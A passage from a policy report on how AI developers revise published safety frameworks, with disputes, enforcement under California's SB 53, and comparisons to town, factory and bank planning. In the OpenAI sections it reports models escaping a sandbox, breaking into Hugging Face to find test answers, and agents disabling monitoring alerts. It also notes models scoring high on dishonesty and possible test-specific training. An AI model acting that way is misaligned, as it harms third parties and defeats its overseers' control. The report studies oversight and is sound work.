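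But the commitments differ greatly in importance, and deleting a promise to pause counts the same as extending the interval between reviews. A new commitment to hold workshops wouldn't compensate for the loss of a firm limit on release. Zhu also coded any change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakened. Leaving out those 54 cases lowers the weakened share from 75% to 70%, so this rule doesn't explain the result.

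Developers often removed numbers from their thresholds, as in the Google DeepMind example. In December 2025, xAI said it would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026, it replaced this with general criteria for acceptable risk. This change came after penalties took effect in California, which fits the idea that liability makes companies vaguer. Across all the developers, however, the share of weakened commitments was slightly lower in revisions after January 2026 (72%) than before (78%), so the law doesn't seem to have started or sped up the trend.

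### What developers tell their readers

On the strict reading, 70% of changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, but draws no conclusion about anyone's motives.

The difference almost disappears on the lenient reading, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the subject of a weakened clause about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they had weakened the clause. Some of these comparisons rest on very few cases, since OpenAI strengthened only two commitments and Anthropic's version 3.0 strengthened only four.

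SB 53 hasn't visibly helped. The strict rate was 60% in the three explained revisions before it took effect and 67% in the five after. That is too few revisions to establish that the law had no effect, and one of the five came from Naver, a South Korean company that the act may not cover. Still, there was little reason to expect an improvement, because a company can meet the law's requirement to justify a new approach to pausing without listing the thirty clauses it changed in the same revision. Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision. Whether this breached the act would depend partly on what counts as a "material" change.

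A redline avoids most of these problems because the developer doesn't choose which changes it shows. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of the eight revisions in Zhu's list, but not for version 3.0, its largest recent revision. To test what a redline adds, Zhu traced the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries alone omitted two of them on the strict reading.

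Redlines have weaknesses too. This one contained fifteen edits, six of them editorial, and readers had to work out which ones mattered. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic did not publicly state whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. In a long revision, a developer could hide an important change among hundreds of punctuation fixes. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. A redline would satisfy this requirement, but publishing both would serve readers better, since each can expose gaps in the other.

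It is hard to judge whether a framework has improved without the old version. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. The new file defined more narrowly which models the framework covered. The change log for Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the three earlier texts were no longer on the company's portal when Zhu collected the documents.

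### How reliable are the counts?

Zhu worked alone, with help from Anthropic's Claude models. One model made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 individually. Other runs of the same model and two different Claude models repeated some or all of the coding, but no second person coded anything independently. Using Claude is awkward because Anthropic's own revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes behind the main result. Nothing suggests that Claude's coding favoured Anthropic, but a rival's model or a human coder would have been a better check.

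The coders agreed closely on which changes were material, but less on whether the developer had announced them. On a sample of fifty commitments, the two other Claude models reached 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

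This matters most for the lenient rate, which fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer figure to use.

Splitting a framework into smaller pieces also makes its developer look more secretive, because one sentence in a change log may cover several altered commitments. When Zhu counted by section, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. There is also no comparable figure for other industries, so banks and chemical companies may leave out just as much when they revise their public policies.

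### Anthropic's retreat from pausing

Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic began to loosen this promise in version 2.0, from October 2024. If a model needed the third tier of safeguards, called ASL-3, before Anthropic could provide them, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", possibly through interim measures that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had approved. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account.

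Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework retained a firm promise to monitor each new model during its initial training and, if the model became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, to pause until that security was in place. But the framework already had an escape clause under which, as Stelling and colleagues note, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones.

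Version 3.0 removed the unilateral promise. The replacement clause applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." Version 3.0 also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

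Anthropic announced this part of the revision openly. It wrote that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that some risks needed industry-wide action. It restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels, at which the old promises would have taken effect. Stelling and colleagues contrast this openness with other developers' unexplained changes, and cite it as evidence that a company can revise its framework more transparently.

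Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) were more critical. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its reviewers are academics and policy experts who grade AI companies. One wrote that "Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. The reviewers made the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and feared a race to the bottom in which companies excuse each other's lower standards.

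Anthropic's argument is strongest if it would never have kept its old promise to pause. A pause by one company might achieve little if a less careful competitor overtook it, and executives facing that prospect might well have found a reason to carry on. In that case, version 3.0 gives readers a more accurate idea of what the company will do. But if Anthropic would have paused, the revision removed a real safeguard.

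The critics are right that the new clause constrains the company much less. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and it would rarely have clear evidence about models that its competitors are developing in secret. The clause wouldn't apply when the race is close, which is when commercial pressure is greatest. If every developer agreed to pause only when it was safely ahead, at most one would have any obligation at a given time, and none would have one in a close race.

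### Grades before and after the revisions

The Future of Life Institute's grades offer a second way to look for improvement. Its panel graded safety frameworks separately in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, and again in July 2026. Four of the five developers with a published framework revised it between the two gradings.

| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Main revision between the two |
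|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Version 3.0 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | No new version of the Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Version 3.1 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Version 2 |
| xAI | D+ | D | December 2025 edition |

Two grades rose, two fell and one stayed the same. The grades often moved in the opposite direction from Zhu's counts. Anthropic's grade rose even though it weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments in version 3.0 and strengthened four. Google DeepMind's grade fell, although it strengthened more commitments than it weakened in version 3.1 and added eleven. xAI's grade also fell while its counts improved. Only Meta, which added 57 commitments, improved on both measures.

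This may be partly because the reviewers graded the whole framework as it stood, while Zhu measured the difference between two versions. Even after Anthropic retreated on pausing, its framework was the most detailed of the group, and the reviewers gave it credit for outside checks on compliance and outside reviews of its risk reports. Whether readers approve of version 3.0 will depend on whether they care more about detail or firm limits.

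The institute also changed its method between the two editions. Two of the eight panellists left and one joined. The second panel received a summary of the new state laws as background, which could have changed what its members considered adequate. Panellists choose their own weights for the four indicators in this category, and the institute averages their grades, so a one-step change in a grade could reflect a change of panellist.

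The reviewers also had different evidence in the two years. The institute sends companies a questionnaire that partly covers their frameworks. Meta declined to answer it in 2025 but did so in 2026, and its grade rose. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, and its grade fell. Some of the changes in grades may therefore reflect how much companies told the institute. Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D- without publishing a framework, partly because reviewers gave it credit for having safety teams. The index also isn't fully independent of Stelling and colleagues' assessment, because it uses SaferAI's indicators, though its own panel does the grading.

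### Other reasons for the changes

None of these measurements isolates the effect of publication, because there are no unpublished frameworks for comparison. The institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for frameworks because neither has published one. Each company would have received the same grade whether it had a good internal plan, a poor one or none.

The companies mostly attribute the changes to other causes. Anthropic blamed the competitive environment for changing its policy on pausing. Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations when it doubled the interval between reviews. In Microsoft's case, SB 53's requirement of at least one review a year may have replaced a stricter voluntary promise. That would be a side effect of regulation, and it could have happened even if the law had let companies keep their frameworks secret.

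SB 53's penalties could also have encouraged Anthropic to drop its promise to pause rather than risk breaking it. The timing offers some support for this, since version 3.0 appeared less than two months after the act took effect. But the promise may never have exposed the company to a fine if Anthropic relies on its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the act. Anthropic had published that framework in December 2025, and Zhu notes that one passage follows the act's language almost word for word.

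Some weaker promises are probably better informed. Google DeepMind may have found that it couldn't measure whether AI research was moving twice as fast, in which case the number gave readers false confidence. But a company that learns this can easily say so. Google DeepMind instead said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

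## What have outside readers found, and did developers change their plans?

Outside readers have found developers apparently breaking their published commitments, sometimes within days. The developers usually replied that the commitment didn't apply, and none of them visibly strengthened a clause in response to a complaint about it. OpenAI made much larger changes in summer 2026, after its agents broke into another company's servers.

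Many of the complaints come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose public dashboard, Watchtower, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of its main cases. The group is a party to these disputes, and the details of the Google and xAI cases come only from its side.

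### OpenAI's missing safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating requires safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that might deceive its developer, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. The Midas Project concluded that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. According to Gallagher, OpenAI mentions "activating associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

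OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the clause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

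Readers can hold OpenAI only to the wording of the clause, though the company may well be right about what it meant. OpenAI set out this interpretation in the safety report for the model that benefited from it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, which seems fair, since OpenAI can amend its own framework.

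The claim about autonomy is harder for outsiders to settle. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the field on benchmarks of autonomous work, but only OpenAI could run the tests it considered relevant. A company in this position has a strong incentive to find that its model falls short of the threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under that policy's old rules, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

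The complaint exposed an ambiguous clause, a defect that OpenAI acknowledged. Five months later, OpenAI had not issued a new version and the clause was still in force when the Future of Life Institute graded the frameworks again in July 2026.

### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

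A Google spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had shown the model to be "safe to launch". A week later, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

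The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, because a developer can also raise a model's puzzle scores by giving it more computation for each answer. Google's first reply is weak either way, because its promise depends on how much performance improves, not on the underlying model. But a large gain on abstract puzzles doesn't necessarily make a model much better at designing weapons or attacking computers.

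In response to the second question, Google did at least disclose that it had run further tests. It didn't share the results, so outsiders still couldn't judge whether the tests were any good. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro was hardly a concession to the Midas Project either, since developers routinely publish one with a new model.

### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. It followed this with a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments, by Gallagher's reckoning. The new version already contained the MASK rule, which barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time.

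One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. The company said the threshold didn't apply because it had built the model for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding agents do. There may be a case for treating coding models differently, but xAI could easily have written that exemption into its rule a week earlier.

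xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which came in just under the limit. The company may have made the model more honest in order to pass, which would count in favour of publishing a number. It may also have trained the model to do well on that particular test.

Outsiders could spot the problem with Grok Code Fast 1 because xAI's rule was definite. In June 2026, xAI replaced that rule with general criteria, and outsiders will find violations of these much harder to catch. There is no public evidence that the criticism caused this change, but if it did, outside scrutiny made the plan worse.

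### A weakness that readers predicted

Some critics object to the whole design of a framework. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, and would press even a company that began with good intentions to drop them. Nineteen months later, Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

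Hermle and Leicht were right about the weak point, but Anthropic couldn't have fixed it by rewording a clause, because the fix required a rule that also bound its competitors. Public criticism of a plan may therefore do more good by persuading legislators than by persuading the developer, although the resulting laws have so far let developers choose their own commitments.

### Changes after the Hugging Face break-in

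In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests.

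Outside readers reexamined OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has a "Critical" level above "High". If a model reaches that level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models had reached it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading. He also noted that the models might not meet the definition, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

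OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. It promised a technical report once it had finished its review.

OpenAI changed its conduct within a month. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused two weeks of training that prepared models for release, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, remained on hold. It also suspended much of its work on Astra, an upcoming model that might have reached the Critical level, until that work met a tougher security standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

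These measures took time and computing power, whereas OpenAI's reply to the February complaint had required almost nothing. The break-in was only one cause. OpenAI said it was tightening its standards more broadly as its models improved, and its concerns about Astra arose within weeks of the attack. The promise in the framework to halt at the Critical level may also have influenced the pause, though OpenAI stopped only part of its development work.

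The evidence that OpenAI changed its practice is stronger than the evidence that it improved its written commitments. The August announcement described a rewrite still in progress. In November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of how it isolates models during research, monitors their use inside the company and guards against misuse after release. An overview of current practice doesn't necessarily commit the company to continuing it. The monitoring also had serious gaps. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, a finding that California's attorney general later cited against the company.

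### Had anyone seen the gap beforehand?

Outside readers had flagged part of the problem in February, when The Midas Project complained about OpenAI's safeguards for models that might misbehave inside the company. OpenAI answered that its model lacked long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days, and in July Johnston asked where the safeguards were.

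However, the warning was about an earlier model, and OpenAI might argue that those safeguards apply to large-scale use of a model inside the company, not to a test of its hacking skills. Better safeguards in February might have led OpenAI to monitor its tests more closely, or might have made no difference. No reader of the framework could have known about the flaw in the package service, or that OpenAI would fail to notice the escape. The victim was the outsider that caught the failure, and it could examine its own servers without needing OpenAI's published plan.

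### Enforcement so far

The February dispute looked like a possible first test of SB 53, which lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Johnston thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the act lets a company choose and change its own plan, and only requires the company to follow it and be honest about it.

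OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although SB 53 did not require the company to report it to the state. The act's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, KQED reported.

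In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which it had once opposed. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover an escape that OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier, in which a model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

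California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him blaming an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

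Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both cited on the front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It is seeking a court order changing OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but a court might count many more violations under the unfair competition law.

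OpenAI responded that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit suggests that publishing a plan exposes a company in at least one way, because a lawyer can compare its assurances with what happened and accuse the company of misleading the public, which no outsider could do with an unpublished plan. But the investigation began with a cyberattack, and even a state with subpoena powers has struggled to get the rest of the evidence. California Department of Justice lawyers say that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing,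 but has answered their subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's framework rules, so four non-profits used the unfair competition law in November to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies have "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm caused by their technology". This is much broader than alleging that a company broke a specific clause of its framework, and probably harder to prove.

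A company can also keep its stronger promises from becoming legally enforceable, as Anthropic did by using a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. Gallagher calls that document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding measures for them.

### Do public scores move companies?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including the training data, the computing power used and the effects on users. It measures general openness, not the quality of safety plans, but it has run long enough to show whether companies react to public scores.

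In the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, ten developers scored an average of 37 out of 100. By May 2024 the average had risen to 58, across fourteen developers. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Some of the rise was therefore a real gain in openness, which the companies made because the researchers asked them specific questions and were going to publish the answers.

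The average then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had added indicators on subjects such as data acquisition and monitoring, and had scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall partly reflects a harder test and a different group of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The largest AI developers mostly came in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. If so, public scoring may be better at improving the worst performers than at producing good ones, though xAI's score shows that it doesn't always improve the worst ones.

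### How often does criticism work?

The disputes over safety frameworks fall into three groups: corrections, explanations without a correction, and complaints that got no direct answer.

| What outsiders noticed | Developer's answer | What happened next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's first framework was mostly placeholders | A fuller version, six months late | xAI added a clear limit on dishonesty | Correction, but the cause is unclear |
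| OpenAI seemed to lack required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | The clause applies only to models with long-range autonomy | No new version of the framework by July 2026 | Explanation without correction |
| Google published no new evaluations for Deep Think | Older evaluations applied, and Google had run extra tests | No known change to the framework in response | Explanation without correction |
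| Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty | The limit didn't cover a coding model | xAI later deleted the number | Explanation, then a weaker text |
| OpenAI's models seemed to reach the Critical level in July 2026 | No answer to Fortune's specific questions | OpenAI paused some work and began a rewrite in August | No direct response, then changes after the accident |

Five disputes at three companies don't show how often outside complaints succeed. Nobody has counted all the complaints outsiders have made, and these five aren't a random sample. Watchdogs have more reason to publicize complaints that companies have rejected than ones they have settled, and journalists are more likely to cover the rejected ones.

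Successful complaints may also leave no public record. If a researcher emails a developer about a badly worded threshold and the company fixes it in the next version without mentioning the email, outsiders will see only an ordinary revision, if they notice it at all. Zhu found that developers failed to fully announce about half of the changes that strengthened a commitment, and private complaints could have prompted many of these. But companies can also ignore private complaints without outsiders knowing, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the public disputes suggest.

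A better estimate would need a record that starts before anyone knows the outcome. Critics could log each complaint, and the clause it concerns, on the day they send it. When the next version comes out, they could compare changes to that clause with changes to similar clauses that nobody had criticized. The Midas Project's dashboard would be a natural place to start if the group also recorded its private complaints and those that turned out to be wrong.

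## What do published plans in other fields show?

Outsiders cannot compare published AI frameworks with secret ones, but other fields have a longer record. Researchers have compared towns, factories, banks and countries that planned in different ways. They have found good evidence that requiring organizations to plan helps, and some evidence that letting experts reject bad plans does too. They have found very little evidence about the effect of publication alone, because the plans in each comparison were usually about equally public.

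### Town plans for floods and earthquakes

Florida and Washington State require many of their cities and counties to write comprehensive plans, which set out where people may build and how the community will protect itself from floods, hurricanes or earthquakes. Local governments must also involve citizens. Raymond Burby, a planning researcher, examined 60 of these planning processes in *Making Plans That Matter* (2003). When a wider range of groups helped draft the plans, the plans were stronger and local governments carried out more of their proposals.

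Burby found in 2001 that plans contained 76% more measures against hazards where planners aimed to give citizens influence over hazard policy, or had similar goals, than where planners had no such goals. But having more measures doesn't necessarily make a plan better.

The main confounder is that towns largely chose how much to involve people. A recent flood might have led to crowded meetings, a strong plan and the money to carry it out.

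Publication can't explain Burby's results, because all of these plans were public documents. The towns differed in how many outsiders helped write the plans. Those outsiders also took part before the local council had committed to a text. In the 1989 accountability experiment, people were less defensive before they had committed to a position.

Getting people to take part can be hard even when their own homes are at risk. In case studies from the same two states, Godschalk, Brody and Burby (2003) found that citizens had little interest in helping to write hazard policies. Planners can make this worse by recruiting only the usual groups, such as developers and neighbourhood associations. A draft threshold for biological risk would probably attract even fewer people, many of them from competitors or campaign groups.

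Plan quality also has more mundane causes. In *Linking planning theories with factors influencing local environmental-plan quality*, Tang and Brody (2009) analysed a random sample of 40 Californian land-use plans. They found that regular updating, the management and sharing of environmental information, and the planners themselves all predicted quality. An organization can update its plan regularly whether or not anyone outside reads it.

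### What counts as taking part

The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* reviews a much larger body of research on environmental decisions. It concludes that public participation is associated with better results on average, but that a badly run process can lead to a worse decision than no participation at all. The reviewers also warn that people who study participation tend to favour it, which may have biased the literature.

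How intensively people participate seems to matter a lot. In the largest collection of cases, Beierle and Cayford rated 239 processes and found that fewer than a quarter of those using public meetings and hearings were highly successful, compared with over 90% of negotiations and mediations. However, some of the intensive processes reached agreement by leaving out awkward people or issues.

Another study in the review covers twelve American sites where the government was cleaning up hazardous materials. At the two most successful, citizens' advisory boards met for two days every two months and had standing committees. Results were generally less satisfactory at the four sites that the Department of Defense ran. At two of those, participation meant little more than giving the public information. These two sites are the closest the review comes to a case of publishing information without involving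 the public, but they are too few to support a conclusion.

Most of these studies measured success by asking the participants, which is a serious weakness. In one experiment, Arvai told 378 people about a NASA decision to use a nuclear generator in space. Everyone received the same information about the risks and benefits, but those who heard that the public had helped make the decision supported it more. Participation can therefore make a plan more popular without improving it.

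Estuary planning shows a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Researchers compared 20 estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with 10 outside it. People in the programme reported more trust, fairness and agreement, but did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. The National Academies reviewers offer three possible reasons: behaviour is harder to change than attitudes, the programme may have attracted the more difficult estuaries, or its progress was only symbolic.

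### Factories that had to write pollution plans

In the 1990s, fourteen US states adopted laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution. These laws are examples of "management-based regulation", which requires a factory to study its own processes and choose its own goals and procedures. Traditional rules instead specify which equipment a factory must install or how much it may release. Under the Massachusetts law, factories had to write a plan but did not have to carry it out.

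Some voluntary schemes take the same approach. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which asks managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and tell the surrounding community about the risks and plans. The programme doesn't specify any technology or level of safety. California's SB 53 similarly leaves AI developers to set their own thresholds, but it requires them to follow what they write.

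Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested the state laws with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared the change in releases at plants under a planning law with the change at plants in other states over the same period. If releases fell by 30% with a law and 10% without one, for instance, only the difference of 20 percentage points would be attributed to the law.

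Plants under planning laws had larger falls in toxic releases than other plants. They were also more likely to practice source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less pollution. Bennear estimates the extra fall at roughly 30%, but it lasted only about six years. Managers may have made the cheapest and easiest improvements first and then run out of them.

The main confounder is whatever else those states were doing. A state that passes a planning law may also send out more inspectors or offer factories more technical help. Comparing each plant with its own past controls for fixed differences between plants, such as location, but not for other policies introduced at about the same time.

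The factories also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on similar programmes, notes that better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can check the figures. A factory that starts to measure its waste properly may find that it releases more than it thought. However, the paper gives some support to Bennear's result. It used the different dates on which states adopted their programmes, and found that such policies can affect releases and that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had a significant effect.

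Another advantage of Bennear's design is that the law required factories to plan. When organizations choose to plan, their enthusiasm could explain the results. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA* reports that 242 local governments with sustainability plans took almost twice as many actions between 2010 and 2015 as 409 governments without them. But a town that cares about sustainability is more likely to write a plan and also more likely to put up solar panels.

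### What disclosure did for factories

Since the late 1980s, the federal Toxics Release Inventory has published how much of each listed chemical a factory releases. Factories in every state had to report to it, so reporting can't be why factories under planning laws improved more than the rest.

The inventory may still have helped factories everywhere cut their releases. Between 1988 and 1994, reported releases fell by more than 45%. But there was no comparison group of factories that kept their releases secret, and regulation probably accounts for part of the decline. Factories reported lower releases into water where the Clean Water Act covered more of their pollutants. Reductions were also larger in states that had set statewide goals, though most of those states had no penalty for missing them.

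The inventory published figures on the pollution itself, so a neighbour could see whether a factory's releases had fallen without reading its plan. The plans could stay largely private. In Massachusetts, a factory kept the full plan on its premises and filed a summary with the state, and a certified planner had to approve the plan. For AI, the equivalent of the inventory would be a public count of how often each company's models escaped their test environments, using a definition that all the companies shared. Neither a framework nor a redline contains that count.

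### Banks' living wills

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the largest American banks to write resolution plans, usually called living wills. Gruenberg (2016) writes in *Determinations and Feedback on Resolution Plans* that banks must show they "can fail in an orderly way under bankruptcy at no cost to taxpayers". Gruenberg chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and reviews the plans with the Federal Reserve. Each living will has a public section and a confidential section, and the regulators read both.

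If the two regulators jointly find that a plan is "not credible" or wouldn't allow an orderly bankruptcy, the bank has to fix it. If it doesn't, they can impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements and restrict the bank's growth or activities, according to a notice on JD Supra. They can eventually force the bank to sell parts of its business.

The regulators can use these powers only if they agree. In 2014, the FDIC was ready to reject several banks' plans but the Federal Reserve disagreed, according to American Banker's *Megabanks bomb living will tests only Citi passes*. They agreed for the first time in April 2016. *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (Grosshandler, Krimminger and colleagues, 2016) lists the five banks whose plans they jointly rejected: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo.

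The Federal Reserve (2016) gave the five banks until October 1 to correct their "deficiencies", the regulators' term for serious faults. *Agencies’ Resolution Plan Feedback* (Ryan, Alix and colleagues, 2016) reports that all eight of the largest banks had either deficiencies or lesser faults, called "shortcomings", and that each had to file a progress report with a public section that October.

| Bank | Who rejected its plan in April 2016 | Immediate threat of sanctions | What happened next |
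|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street | Both regulators | Yes | Fixed its deficiencies by December 2016; no shortcomings in its 2017 plan |
| Bank of America | Both regulators | Yes | Fixed its deficiencies by December 2016; shortcomings in its 2017 plan |
| Wells Fargo | Both regulators | Yes | Still had deficiencies in December 2016; fixed them by April 2017; shortcomings in its 2017 plan |
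| Goldman Sachs | FDIC only | No | No deficiencies in its 2017 plan, but some shortcomings |
| Morgan Stanley | Federal Reserve only | No | No deficiencies in its 2017 plan, but some shortcomings |
| Citigroup | Neither | No | No deficiencies or shortcomings in its 2017 plan |

### Publicity or the threat of sanctions?

The 2016 findings brought the five banks detailed corrections, a clearer standard, bad publicity and a deadline backed by sanctions, all on the same day. The Federal Reserve published its letters to the banks, so investors and journalists could read what was wrong. FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations* notes that the regulators also set out the seven elements they use to assess plans, which partly answered criticism from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

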